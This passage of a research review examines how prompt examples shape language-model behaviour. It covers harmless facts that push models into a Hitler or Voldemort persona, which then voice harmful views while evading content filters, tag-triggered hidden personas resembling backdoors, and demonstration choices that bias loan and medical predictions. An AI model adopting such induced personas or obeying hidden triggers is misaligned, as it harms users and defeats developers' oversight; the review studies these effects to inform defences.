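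The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because a clear instruction from someone with more authority should stop a model that is mainly following an implied request. Liu and colleagues tested this on Gemini with prompts that told the model to imitate the harmful advice. Without a system message, 40% to 56% of answers were misaligned. With a system message that described the advice as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each test was misaligned.

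The message did not stop the model from using the marked text. In a separate check, the model correctly extracted a code from that text in all 64 attempts. However, the researchers used fixed prompts and did not test whether people could get around the system message by adapting their wording. A developer would also need to know which parts of a prompt to mark as untrusted, and useful demonstrations are there for the model to imitate.

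## Harmless facts about a notorious person

True, harmless facts in a prompt can change how a model answers unrelated questions, even though, unlike reckless advice, they give it nothing bad to imitate. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), Benji Berczi, Kyuhee Kim, Cozmin Ududec and James Requeima gave models short questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life. One question is where the speaker was born, and the answer is in Austria, near the German border. Others cover his favourite music and daily habits, and none expresses a political or moral view. Any one of these facts might fit many people, but together they point to Hitler.

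### From a few facts to a new identity

Each test put one new question after the facts. Five questions asked for the speaker's name, birthplace, year of birth and parents' names. Five others, taken from earlier work on emergent misalignment, asked about unrelated matters, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers asked each question 20 times for each number of facts. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers about identity matched Hitler and scored the other answers from 0 to 100 for alignment.

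Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time after about six facts and almost always after 15. The first few facts had little effect, but the rate then rose steeply before levelling off. Its alignment score on the unrelated questions fell after about the same number of facts. The researchers report a fall from about 92 to 53 in their summary, but a score of only 20 to 30 after 32 facts in their detailed results. They do not explain the difference, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

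The effect also depended on the questions. On a broader set of 38, which included questions about daily life, science, ethics and AI, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74. The persona made little difference to many of these answers, especially those about AI and society. The original five questions invite the speaker to reveal a character, so they probably show the effect near its strongest.

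GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler almost as readily, up to about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Qwen3 Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B followed the same pattern as Llama but needed more facts, and GPT-OSS was the most resistant.

GPT-4.1 was more susceptible than Llama to another persona, the Terminator, a film character who is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. When the prompt contained examples about the Terminator and gave the year as 1984, GPT-4.1 answered as the killer about 44% of the time after one example and 70% to 79% of the time after more. Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples. When the year was 1995, both models answered as the killer only 2% to 8% of the time. The researchers suggest that a model's susceptibility may depend on how strongly its training data represent each character, but they could not check this for GPT-4.1 because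 OpenAI does not publish its training data.

Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the work to nine personas and thirteen models. Three to ten facts were enough for models to adopt the identity at least half the time. Models fully adopted the identities of harmless figures with almost no misalignment, but when given facts about harmful figures, they voiced those figures' characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. Whether a model becomes harmful therefore depends on whom the facts describe, since neither a long biography nor a departure from the assistant's usual identity is enough by itself.

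The prompts are also hard to screen, because facts such as a person's taste in music contain no harmful text for a filter to detect. In tests by Kim and colleagues, content filters flagged 3% of the prompts with accumulated facts, compared with 24% to 33% of the prompts that directly told the model to adopt the same persona.

### A persona that appears only with its tag

In another version, the researchers mixed facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, such as a reply that an AI has no birthplace. Only the Hitler facts had a formatting tag. When the final question also had the tag, the model identified as Hitler almost every time. Without the tag, it behaved more like the normal assistant.

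The researchers then moved the tags to the assistant answers. The model answered normally when the question had a tag and took on the persona when it had none. It had therefore learned from the prompt which speaker went with which format, and the tag had no meaning of its own. In both versions, the tagged examples took effect faster.

The result resembles the backdoor in the film reviews, where the string "cf" made GPT-4 give the label an attacker had chosen. Here the cue changed who seemed to be speaking, so it could affect answers on any subject.

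A similar split could arise without an attacker. If a company collects examples from two sources with different layouts, a model might associate a different manner with each layout. The experiment shows that models can learn such a split from a prompt, but it used a sharp contrast between a dictator and an assistant. It does not show how often subtler differences would have the same effect.

### Counter-examples against a fine-tuned persona

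If facts in a prompt can create a persona, ordinary assistant answers might remove one. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, with up to five passes through the data, and then put counter-examples in the prompt. In one, a user asks the assistant whether it wears glasses, and it replies that it is an AI with no physical form.

They measured how much of the lost alignment score came back:

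share recovered = (*A*c − *A*f)/(*A*₀ − *A*f)

*A*₀ is the score before fine-tuning, *A*f the score after it, and *A*c the fine-tuned model's score with counter-examples in the prompt. As an invented example, suppose fine-tuning lowers the score from 90 to 40. Recovering 68% of the gap would raise it to 74, and recovering 14% would raise it only to 47.

Those percentages are the actual results after two and five epochs. Without counter-examples, the model had identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two epochs and 99% after five. The researchers think further training makes the model's initial expectation of the persona so strong that examples in a prompt can no longer shift it. The later model may instead just need more counter-examples, as models with stronger safety training needed more insults before they became insulting. Testing a much longer series of counter-examples could help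 distinguish between these explanations.

Four or eight counter-examples made the Hitler identity more common in the models trained for one or two epochs. The researchers suspect that the question-and-answer format brought out what the model had learned in fine-tuning before the content of the answers had much effect.

The researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona only when a tag was present. When the question included the tag, the model identified as Hitler 60% of the time. Counter-examples with the tag reduced this rate to zero, but after counter-examples without the tag, it rose to 72%.

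The failure of the untagged examples makes sense if the model makes separate predictions for the tagged and untagged formats. It already predicts an ordinary assistant's answer when there is no tag, so an untagged example adds no new information and is poor evidence about the tagged format. A tagged assistant answer directly contradicts what the model predicts with the tag.

Separate expectations explain why the rate did not fall, but not why it rose. The researchers argue that the untagged answers sharpen the contrast between the formats, which strengthens the persona when the tag appears. The evidence for a real increase is weak. If each rate comes from 100 answers, like the others in the experiment, the 12-point difference has a standard error of about 6.6 points even if every answer was independent, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +25 points.

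The format of the counter-examples used to repair such a model matters more than their number. They have to use the format that triggers the bad behaviour, and a developer who does not know about the tag has no reason to use it.

### Why bird names did not work

Fine-tuning can change a model's outlook even when the training data contains no biographical facts. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

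Berczi's team included up to 90 of these bird names in a prompt and found essentially no change of persona. Sets of examples about German cities and Israeli dishes also failed to change it. Examples about the US presidents Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt did work. After 32 examples, 40% to 60% of answers were related to the presidents.

The researchers conclude that a prompt can bring out a persona only if that persona is coherent and well represented in the model's training data. Hitler's biography, habits and opinions appear together in many texts, so evidence of one leads the model to produce the others too. A list of old bird names doesn't describe any particular person, and the narrow rule "use old names for birds" fully explains it.

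A difference in form could also explain the failures. The answers about Hitler are in the first person, so each one describes the speaker, whereas a bird's name does not. To separate the effect of fame from that of form, researchers could give models first-person facts about people who appear in few texts.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) came close to doing this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They gave Llama 3.3 70B first-person facts about ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. With 32 facts, the model adopted the character 50.4% of the time on average. The rate was 80% to 100% for the more famous characters and zero for the more obscure ones.

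This supports the idea that fame matters, but the test mostly asked for names and biographical details. A model could take on an anonymous spiritualist's outlook and still score zero because it has no name to give. If all five invented types scored zero, the ten real figures would average about 76%. The failures so far are better evidence of which identities a model can recognise than of which attitudes it can pick up.

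### Whether the model is playing a part

A reader who tried to repeat the Hitler experiment objected in the comments that Llama seemed to know what was going on. Given 15 facts and a question about gender roles, it replied that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of someone. In another attempt, it described the probable views of "the individual in question" without adopting them. The reader suspected the model was following an implied instruction to play a part rather than taking on a persona in any deeper sense.

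Berczi agreed with much of this. He replied that models realise the user wants them to adopt a persona and then work out which one from the examples, so persona adoption in a prompt "is largely role-play". But he argued that many models still take on the character's typical behaviour, and that the only difference from fine-tuning may be whether the model is aware that it is playing a role. In the team's early findings, some first-person answers showed this awareness, as did some third-person answers, while others gave no sign of it.

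The reader put all the facts into a single user message, as Afonin and colleagues did with their bad advice. Kim and colleagues presented the facts as ordinary conversation turns and found that models adopted the persona. The single-message format might explain some of the third-person replies, although Berczi's team saw similar awareness in its own tests.

Role-play can be compatible with the idea that models adopt personas. According to the persona selection model, an account from Anthropic, even the usual assistant is a character that the language model simulates, and that character's traits largely determine how the assistant behaves. On this view, the facts about Hitler lead the model to replace one character with another. It is still uncertain how stable the new character is and how much changes besides the name.

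### Measurements that could tell them apart

When asked who it is, a model that is only playing a character could give the same answer as one that has taken on the character's identity. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *Personascope* (2026), therefore asked models to step out of any character and say who they were, or whether they were currently playing a role. From such answers they calculated a depth score between 0 and 1. A second score, value drift, mainly measures whether the persona makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests and give less aligned answers.

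The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

| Source of the persona | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with a tag, tag present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning without a tag | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When a user asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its prompt refused, while the others gave advice. This fits Berczi's view that a persona from examples is shallower than one from fine-tuning.

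The system prompt complicates that view, because it produced the highest scores but explicitly instructed GPT-4.1 to role-play and answer all later questions in character. A model that stayed in character when asked to step out may only have been obeying that instruction. A bare statement that the model was Voldemort gave a depth of 0.85 but a value drift of just 0.18. Depth, as Berczi and colleagues measure it, shows how persistently a model stays in character, but not whether it is acting.

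Models whose persona depended on a tag acknowledged playing a role 95% of the time when asked leading questions, but only 45% of the time when asked open ones. Results also varied by developer. Examples in the prompt barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior, while Llama 3.3 70B behaved much like GPT-4.1.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether what a model says differs from what it represents as true. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones, then applied it to false claims that the character the model was imitating would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an aether. Facts in a prompt, system prompts and ordinary fine-tuning on a character's answers all changed what the models said but had little effect on the probe's readings.

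In a second test, the researchers had the model assert one of these false beliefs, then told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. After ordinary fine-tuning on a character, Llama maintained the belief only 14.2% of the time, and it often retracted the belief while still speaking in character. A more intensive method of character training raised the figure to 62.3%.

These results weaken the contrast between prompts and fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning also produced a shallow persona, so how a developer trains a model seems to matter more than whether its weights have changed. The comparison with Berczi's team is inexact because Sturgeon and colleagues trained each model on 300 answers in character and also used a persona prompt during testing, whereas the Hitler models learned from 90 biographical facts.

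The probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than to whether the model treats it as true. And it measures beliefs about facts, while a Hitler persona is dangerous mostly because of its values, so a model could represent every fact correctly and still give a user cruel advice.

A better test would be to create the same persona by prompting and by fine-tuning, then have a user sincerely ask for help in a situation where the character would do harm. If the model played the character only because the context suggested that the user wanted a performance, it should stop once the user clearly needs a real answer.

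## Stereotypes and group imbalance in the choice of examples

The facts about Hitler changed who seemed to be speaking. Examples can also change how a model treats the people it is asked about, such as patients or loan applicants. A prompt can favour one group through what its examples say about the groups, how often each group appears, or how often each receives the favourable label. Correcting one of these does not correct the others. A prompt with equal numbers of women and men can still show every woman as a nurse, or show most of the women's loan applications being refused.

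### A loan prompt with two labels changed

Suppose a lender gives a model eight past applications with their decisions, four from men and four from women. In one version of the prompt, the lender approved two of the men and two of the women. The second version has the same applications, but one of the refused men is approved and one of the approved women is refused. Both prompts show as many women as men, and in both the lender approved half the applicants. Only the approval rates by gender differ, with 75% of men and 25% of women approved in the second prompt.

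Researchers measure this kind of imbalance in a set of examples with base rate parity:

*b* = *P*(*Y* = 1 | *A* = 1) − *P*(*Y* = 1 | *A* = 0)

*Y* = 1 means the label is favourable, and *A* is 1 for one group (here men) and 0 for the other. A value of zero means the groups are equal, despite the name. The first prompt scores 0 and the second 0.5.

The lender then tests both prompts on 100 new men and 100 new women. In each group, 50 people would repay the loan and 50 would not. The results below are invented.

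| Prompt | Applicants | Approved, of 50 who would repay | Approved, of 50 who would not | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal labels | Men | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| Equal labels | Women | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| Unequal labels | Men | 45 | 15 | 60% |
| Unequal labels | Women | 30 | 5 | 35% |

The demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. With *f*(*X*) as the model's prediction, *DemoShapley* (2024), a paper on measuring the value of individual demonstrations, writes it as:

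|*P*(*f*(*X*) = 1 | *A* = 1) − *P*(*f*(*X*) = 1 | *A* = 0)|

For the second prompt, it is 25 points. This measure does not depend on who would repay, but the equalized odds difference does. It is the larger of two gaps between the groups, the gap in true-positive rates (the model's approval rate among people who would repay) and the gap in false-positive rates (its approval rate among those who would not). The true-positive rates are 90% and 60%, and the false-positive rates are 30% and 10%, so the equalized odds difference is 30 points. Some researchers use only the true-positive gap, a measure called equality of opportunity.

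The model's accuracy falls only from 80% to 77.5%, so a lender who checked nothing else could easily miss the change.

The two measures can give different results. If 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay, a model that made no mistakes would have an equalized odds difference of zero but a demographic parity difference of 20 points. A model that refuses everyone also gets a perfect score on both measures.

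Deleting the applicants' sex from the records might not solve the problem. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés designed for Singapore and found that models could infer an applicant's ethnicity from language cues and gender from hobbies and activities. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women. A model could also use clues like these to link a new applicant to one group of examples in the lender's prompt.

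### Stereotypes in examples about occupations

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) uses WinoBias to study how examples portray a group. WinoBias is a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two people by occupation and contain a pronoun, and the model has to choose which person the pronoun refers to. In half the sentences, the pronoun could refer to either person, as in "The carpenter phoned the cashier because he was late." In the other half, grammar and meaning allow only one answer, as in "The carpenter met the cashier and paid him."

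For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. If a model chose the carpenter in 80% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 30% of those with a female one, the carpenter's score would be +50. Occupations the model associates with women have negative scores. The model's overall bias is the average of the scores, ignoring their signs.

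Adding three examples to the prompt changed bias only slightly. Bias fell from 27.8 points to 25.7 in Llama 3 8B and from 28.2 to 27.1 in Falcon 40B, but rose from 9.9 to 11.2 in Llama 3 70B. The choice of model affected bias far more than these examples did.

The researchers then gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 examples. The right answer matched the usual association between an occupation and a gender in the stereotypical examples and contradicted it in the anti-stereotypical ones. The neutral prompts combined both kinds in nearly equal numbers with ambiguous sentences whose right answer was "Unknown". The accuracy figures cover only the unambiguous test sentences.

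| Examples | Bias with 20 | Bias with 100 | Accuracy with 20 | Accuracy with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 27.1 | 30.6 | 97.9% | 96.9% |
| Neutral | 26.3 | 18.3 | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| Anti-stereotypical | 24.3 | 20.6 | 97.4% | 90.5% |

Without examples, the model's bias was 27.8 points and its accuracy was 94.9%. Stereotypical examples therefore made the model only slightly more biased, perhaps because they added little to what it had already learned. A hundred examples of either of the other two kinds reduced the bias but also lowered accuracy.

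The neutral prompts reduced performance the most, by nearly 12 points. Their "Unknown" answers may be partly responsible. If the model learned to answer "Unknown" more often, it would choose each occupation less often with either pronoun. This would shrink the gap between pronouns but also produce errors on sentences with a clear answer. It cannot explain the anti-stereotypical result, since those prompts had no "Unknown" answers.

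The lowest bias, 15.1 points, came from 100 anti-stereotypical examples in which the most biased occupations appeared most often. When anti-stereotypical examples covered all occupations equally, the bias was 20.6 points, so the weighting accounts for much of the improvement. The researchers based the weights on the model's own scores on WinoBias, which they also used for the test. A developer copying the method would first have to measure the model's bias, and might reduce bias less for occupations they hadn't measured.

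### How bias can shrink and keep its pattern

Even with the weighted prompt, the scores of the 40 occupations had a correlation of 0.91 with the model's original scores, which the researchers took from its answer probabilities before they used prompts with answer options. The correlation was at least 0.90 for every number and kind of examples they tested. The model was less biased but still associated much the same occupations with men and with women.

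These findings are compatible because a correlation ignores the size of the scores. If *s* is an occupation's original score and every new score equals *a* + *c* × *s*, where *c* is positive, the correlation is exactly 1. Here are four invented occupations:

| Occupation | Original score | Halved | Halved, then lowered by 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | +60 | +30 | +15 |
| Guard | +20 | +10 | −5 |
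| Cashier | −20 | −10 | −25 |
| Nurse | −60 | −30 | −45 |
| Average size | 40 | 20 | 22.5 |

All three columns have a correlation of 1 with one another, even though the guard's association changes from male to female in the last column. With the weighted prompt, the bias for many occupations similarly changed direction on the unambiguous sentences. On the ambiguous ones, it shrank but kept its direction.

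Sivakumar and colleagues call the correlation a measure of bias transfer and conclude that developers need to correct biases in the model before anyone prompts it. The correlation is good evidence that the examples did not replace the model's existing associations, but it measures the remaining harm poorly, because someone affected by the model's choices would benefit from a smaller bias even if its pattern stayed the same.

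A direct statement about gender in two occupations changed the pattern more than the examples did. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B that most people in one stereotypically female occupation were men and most people in one stereotypically male occupation were women, its bias fell to 9.3 points and the correlation became −0.47. Accuracy was 96.0%, slightly higher than without the statement. Replacing "most" with "all" gave a bias of 18.1 points and a correlation of −0.62, and accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype fell to 80.5%.

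The researchers checked that an irrelevant statement, such as one saying that all people are alive, did not have this effect. But the relevant statements apparently named the occupations in each question, which gives them an advantage over a fixed set of examples. Their effect also varied across models. With the word "all", the correlation was −0.80 in Llama 3 70B but +0.87 in Falcon 40B, where the original pattern largely survived.

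### When one group receives more positive labels

In the lender's prompt, only the labels differed between men and women, and nothing described either group in a stereotyped way. Wang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in their 2023 evaluation of GPT models. They used 32 demonstrations from Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They varied the base rate parity of the demonstrations separately from that of the test set, to distinguish an imbalance in the prompt from a real difference between the groups in the test set.

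In *BiasICL*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025, Xu, Janizek and colleagues applied a similar design to models that interpret images. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant and to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The skin photographs came from people with light or dark skin, and the X-rays from men and women.

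The researchers kept the number of demonstrations constant and increased the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels. In most tests, the models' predictions moved in the same direction as the labels. The gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions reached about 30 points for the skin lesions and 10 for the X-rays. Both groups had the same share of positive cases in each test set, so the correct gap was zero.

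A model can use a difference between groups only if it can tell which group a new patient belongs to. Even without demonstrations, the models identified skin type very accurately from the photographs. They were much less accurate at identifying sex from an X-ray, though still better than chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why the X-ray effect was smaller, and that the effect will grow as models get better at recognising such attributes. This is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in other ways, and two tasks are too few to isolate the cause.

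Balancing the labels across groups did not always make predictions equal. When the two skin types had the same share of malignant lesions in the prompt, GPT-4o still became about 10 points more likely to predict cancer for patients with dark skin, although it had shown almost no gap without demonstrations. Gemini started with a gap of about 20 points in the same direction, and balanced demonstrations reduced it modestly. On the X-rays, both models' predictions stayed roughly equal for men and women regardless of the number of balanced demonstrations.

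The skin test used 104 photographs, 52 of each skin type, so a 10-point gap represents about five patients and could much more easily be due to chance than the 30-point gap. The researchers repeated their tests of unequal labels with three random selections of demonstrations, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of demonstrations, but not how much it would vary with new patients.

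Xu and colleagues advise developers to match the labels in a prompt to the population where they will use the model, both overall and within each group. The advice is sensible for skin cancer, because a biopsy had established the right label for every photograph. It would be risky for the lender, whose labels are past decisions. If the lender used to refuse creditworthy women, matching the prompt to its records would preserve that mistake.

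### Showing more of one group

In the skin test, the number of examples from each group made surprisingly little difference, though it could matter even when the labels are fair. The researchers gave GPT-4o demonstrations from patients with dark skin only, light skin only, or equal numbers of both. In all three cases, its F1 score improved for patients with dark skin and got worse for those with light skin, so the skin type of the patients in the prompt did not cause the change.

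Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, reach a different conclusion about tables of personal data. They recommend prioritizing the group with fewer records, which is women in the Adult data. For GPT-3.5, they compared prompts with equal numbers of men and women to prompts with only women. Half the people in each prompt had high incomes.

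| Examples | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 22.3 points | 32.0 points |
| Men and women | 73.1% | 16.9 points | 18.8 points |
| Women only | 73.3% | 15.8 points | 18.6 points |

Most of the improvement came from adding examples of any kind. Removing the men from the examples narrowed the demographic parity difference by only another 1.1 points. The rates in the paper are consistent with a test of 256 men and 256 women, in which 1.1 points is about three people. Averages over five random selections of examples support the direction of the change, but the change is too small to justify the recommendation by itself.

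A second experiment gives better evidence that the group in the examples matters. When the researchers changed the recorded gender to male in a prompt that contained only women, the demographic parity difference rose from 14.5 to 22.7 points and accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.2%. When they changed men to women in another prompt, the difference fell from 20.3 to 16.8 points and accuracy fell from 71.5% to 70.9%. The incomes and other details stayed the same, so the recorded gender must have influenced the predictions.

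Whichever group the prompt showed received more predictions of high income. When the examples showed women instead of men, for example, the model recognised 43.0% of the women with high incomes, up from 39.8%. This may be because half the people in the prompt were high earners, a larger share than the model would otherwise have predicted among women. If so, showing women helped because of their income labels, and a prompt with only low-earning women might have the opposite effect.

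The researchers tested prompts in which all the women had the same income label and found a demographic parity difference of 15.6 points. The paper contradicts itself on whether that label was high or low, so the result cannot settle the question.

### Five ways to choose ten examples

Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, compared five ways of choosing ten demonstrations for a prompt. They tested 12 models, including versions of Llama and GPT-3.5, on detecting hate speech aimed at different racial groups, identifying the occupation of a man or woman from a biography, and judging the sentiment of tweets in African-American or standard American English.

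The fairness score depends on recall, the share of items with a given label that the model labels correctly. The table shows the average F1 score, then the largest gap in recall between groups, in points.

| Examples | Hate speech | Occupations | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8, gap 13.4 | 38.8, gap 5.2 | 39.6, gap 3.4 |
| Random | 49.6, gap 21.1 | 66.0, gap 11.8 | 42.9, gap 2.9 |
| Similar to the test item | 52.1, gap 22.5 | 62.3, gap 9.2 | 50.9, gap 2.3 |
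| Varied in content | 46.3, gap 22.7 | 66.1, gap 11.6 | 43.9, gap 3.3 |
| Same group as the test item | 49.2, gap 20.0 | 65.8, gap 10.8 | 43.2, gap 5.4 |
| Representative of the groups | 50.6, gap 17.8 | 64.4, gap 10.4 | 43.0, gap 3.2 |

Compared with a random selection, a representative selection, such as five biographies of women and five of men, narrowed the gap on two of the tasks. It lowered F1 by 1.6 points on occupations and did not lower it on the other tasks. The benefit is modest, given that the method requires a group label for every example in the store.

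Aguirre and colleagues favour examples similar to the test item as the best compromise between performance and fairness. Similar examples had the smallest gap on sentiment and the smallest of any selection method on occupations, but they did slightly worse than random ones on hate speech. They also call the same-group method the least successful, but their averages do not clearly support this, since that method had a smaller gap than random selection on two of the three tasks.

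The small gaps without examples are misleading, because some models could hardly do the tasks. On occupations, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca scored 2.3 without examples and 82.1 with them. A model that is almost never right has little room for a difference between groups. Similarly, on hate speech, the model UL2 had no gap when given same-group examples, but its F1 score of 44.4 was below the 45.2 from random guessing.

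Averages over 12 models also hide large differences. With certain examples, some models became both more accurate and more equal across groups, while others improved on one measure and got worse on the other. Adding the person's group to the prompt did not help consistently either. With varied examples, it raised the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca's F1 score on occupations from 2 to 80 but widened the gap between groups from zero to 19 points.

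For comparison, the researchers trained a much smaller model, BERTweet, to detect hate speech. Ordinary training gave an F1 score of 72.7 with a gap of 60.0 points. Adding a penalty for unequal recall during training reduced the gap to 13.1 points and raised the F1 score to 73.2. None of the prompted models matched this F1 score. The researchers point out that a developer with enough labelled data to search for good examples may therefore do better by training a classifier.

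### Searching for a fair prompt

A computer can test many combinations of examples and keep those that lead the model to treat groups most equally. Hu and colleagues divided the Adult training data by gender and income and grouped similar records within each part. They then tested small sets of records as prompt examples on separate validation data, scored each set for F1 and equalized odds, and used records from successful sets more often in later rounds.

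With eight examples, all women, the search produced an accuracy of 77.9%, a demographic parity difference of 6.6 points and an equalized odds difference of 10.9 points. Eight randomly chosen examples of women gave an accuracy of 74.8% and differences of 15.2 and 18.0 points. The search therefore improved fairness far more than the choice between a mixed prompt and one with only women, and it did not reduce accuracy. It requires labelled validation data and many calls to the model, and a prompt chosen for GPT-3.5 may not suit another model.

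A search with a similar name pursues a different kind of fairness. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models*, wanted prompts that do not favour one answer label over another. To test a prompt, they replace the question with a meaningless string, such as "[N/A]", and examine the probabilities of the possible answers. Since the string gives no reason to prefer any label, the probabilities should be equal. The prompt's score is their entropy:

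fair(ρ) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*)

Here ρ is the prompt and *p*(*y*) is the probability of label *y* after the meaningless string. With two labels and natural logarithms, the score is 0.69 if each label has a probability of 50%, and 0.50 if the probabilities are 80% and 20%.

Trying every selection and order of examples quickly becomes impractical, so Ma and colleagues propose two methods that need less computation. One scores each example individually and keeps the best few, placing the fairest nearest the question. The other repeatedly adds to the front of the prompt the example that raises its score most, and stops when no example raises it. They report relative improvements of over 10% compared with earlier selection methods on various tasks.

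Those improvements are in accuracy, which doesn't measure whether a model treats social groups equally. For example, each of the lender's two prompts contains four approvals and four refusals, so a model could give both answers equal probability after a meaningless string and still favour men over women in real applications. The researchers acknowledge that what they call bias differs from social bias, and they suggest extending their method to social bias. That extension would have to compare the model's answers for different groups.

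### Reversing every label

In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 fifty randomly chosen examples with all their labels reversed. In the examples from the Adult data, high earners were labeled as low earners and vice versa. This table compares the results with those from correctly labeled examples and from no examples.

| Examples | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | True-positive gap | Demographic parity difference |
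|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 74.2% | 48.3 points | 39.9 points |
| Correct labels | 89.9% | 78.1% | 27.1 points | 25.7 points |
| Reversed labels | 68.2% | 61.4% | 3.7 points | 14.8 points |

With reversed labels, the true-positive gap almost disappeared, but accuracy was 21.7 points lower for women and 16.7 points lower for men than with correct examples. The published rates imply that about 13% of the women and 30% of the men had high incomes. A program that always answered "low" would therefore have been right for about 87% of the women and 70% of the men, well above the accuracy with reversed labels.

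The model closed the gap by predicting high incomes much more often. According to the same rates, it wrongly classified about 34% of low-earning women and 45% of low-earning men as high earners, a false-positive gap of about 11 points. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the true-positive and false-positive gaps, so it would improve much less than the true-positive gap does.

On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, reversing the labels lowered the true-positive gap between African Americans and other people from 21.4 points to 7.7, but accuracy fell below 50% for both groups. The paper says that reversing the labels minimised the gaps on every dataset, but on German Credit, a dataset about loans, reversing them widened the true-positive gap between men and women from 0.3 points with correct examples to 17.0.

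The researchers take the Adult and COMPAS results as further evidence that GPT-3.5 acquired its biases in training. The model's large gap without any examples is better evidence of this. Reversed labels damage everything the model learned about a task, including valid links between education and income, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean that the labels removed a prejudice specifically.

The effect of reversal probably also depends on the model. Wei and colleagues found that small models tend not to follow flipped labels, so a small model given the same 50 examples might keep both its accuracy and its bias.

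### Why the studies disagree

Some conflicts between these results come from how researchers measure fairness. In one of Hu's experiments, the prompt contained only men, and the researchers changed their income labels so that all were the same. The share of men GPT-3.5 predicted to have high incomes then fell from 41.4% to 28.1%, and the share of women fell from 21.1% to 12.1%. This made the model fairer as measured by the difference between the two shares, which fell from 20.3 points to 16.0, but less fair as measured by their ratio, since women went from about 51% as likely as men to receive the favourable prediction to 43%.

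The results also depend on the composition of the test. Hu's team and Liu's both used GPT-3.5 and the Adult dataset. According to the published rates, half of the men and half of the women in Hu's test had high incomes, while in Liu's test men were more than twice as likely as women to have them. A model that predicted every income correctly would therefore have a demographic parity difference of zero on Hu's test and about 17 points on Liu's, so we can't tell whose examples worked better by comparing the two sets of results directly.

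The task and the model evidently affect the result too. Aguirre's team used the same measure throughout, yet the best selection method changed from one task to another. In the study by Xu's team, balanced examples created a gap in GPT-4o but slightly narrowed one in Gemini on the same photographs. A developer therefore has to test a selection method on the system where it will be used.

The oldest results may be misleading when applied to newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models as recruiters, 13 of them for gender, with over 24,000 paired job postings per model. GPT-3.5 favoured male candidates by 1.9 percentage points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap. OpenAI's models went from favouring white candidates by 2.1 points in 2023 to favouring Black candidates by 0.6 points in 2024, and showed no racial gap in 2026. The audit measured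 hiring decisions rather than the effect of demonstrations, but a prompt full of women's records that offset a bias against women in GPT-3.5 could create or widen a bias against men in a model that no longer has the original bias.

More recent research tries to control the effect of group membership more directly. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studies models that make predictions from tables of examples. It considers both balancing the groups and transforming the examples to remove correlations with a sensitive attribute such as sex. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) compares choosing examples at random or by similarity with choosing them from clusters, which is meant to cover more kinds of patients.

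*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead aims to build fairness constraints into the model's training, before the model is given a task. Many established fairness methods are designed for developers who train a model for each task and can add a constraint during that training. A model that learns a new task from its prompt has no such step. The paper's constraints use demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. A model can satisfy one of these measures and fail another, so the developer still has to decide which matters for the people affected.

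## Past work that agents reuse as examples

An agent with a memory produces its own examples as it works. Software saves what the agent did on each task and adds some of those records to the prompt when a similar task comes up. A lender who puts eight past decisions in a prompt can count the approvals first, but often nobody reads the records that an agent reuses.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, which answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network. All three went through the same cycle:

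1. The agent receives a task and carries it out.
2. Software stores the task together with what the agent did.
3. When a new task arrives, the software looks for the stored tasks that most resemble it.
4. The matching records go into the prompt as demonstrations, and the agent imitates them.
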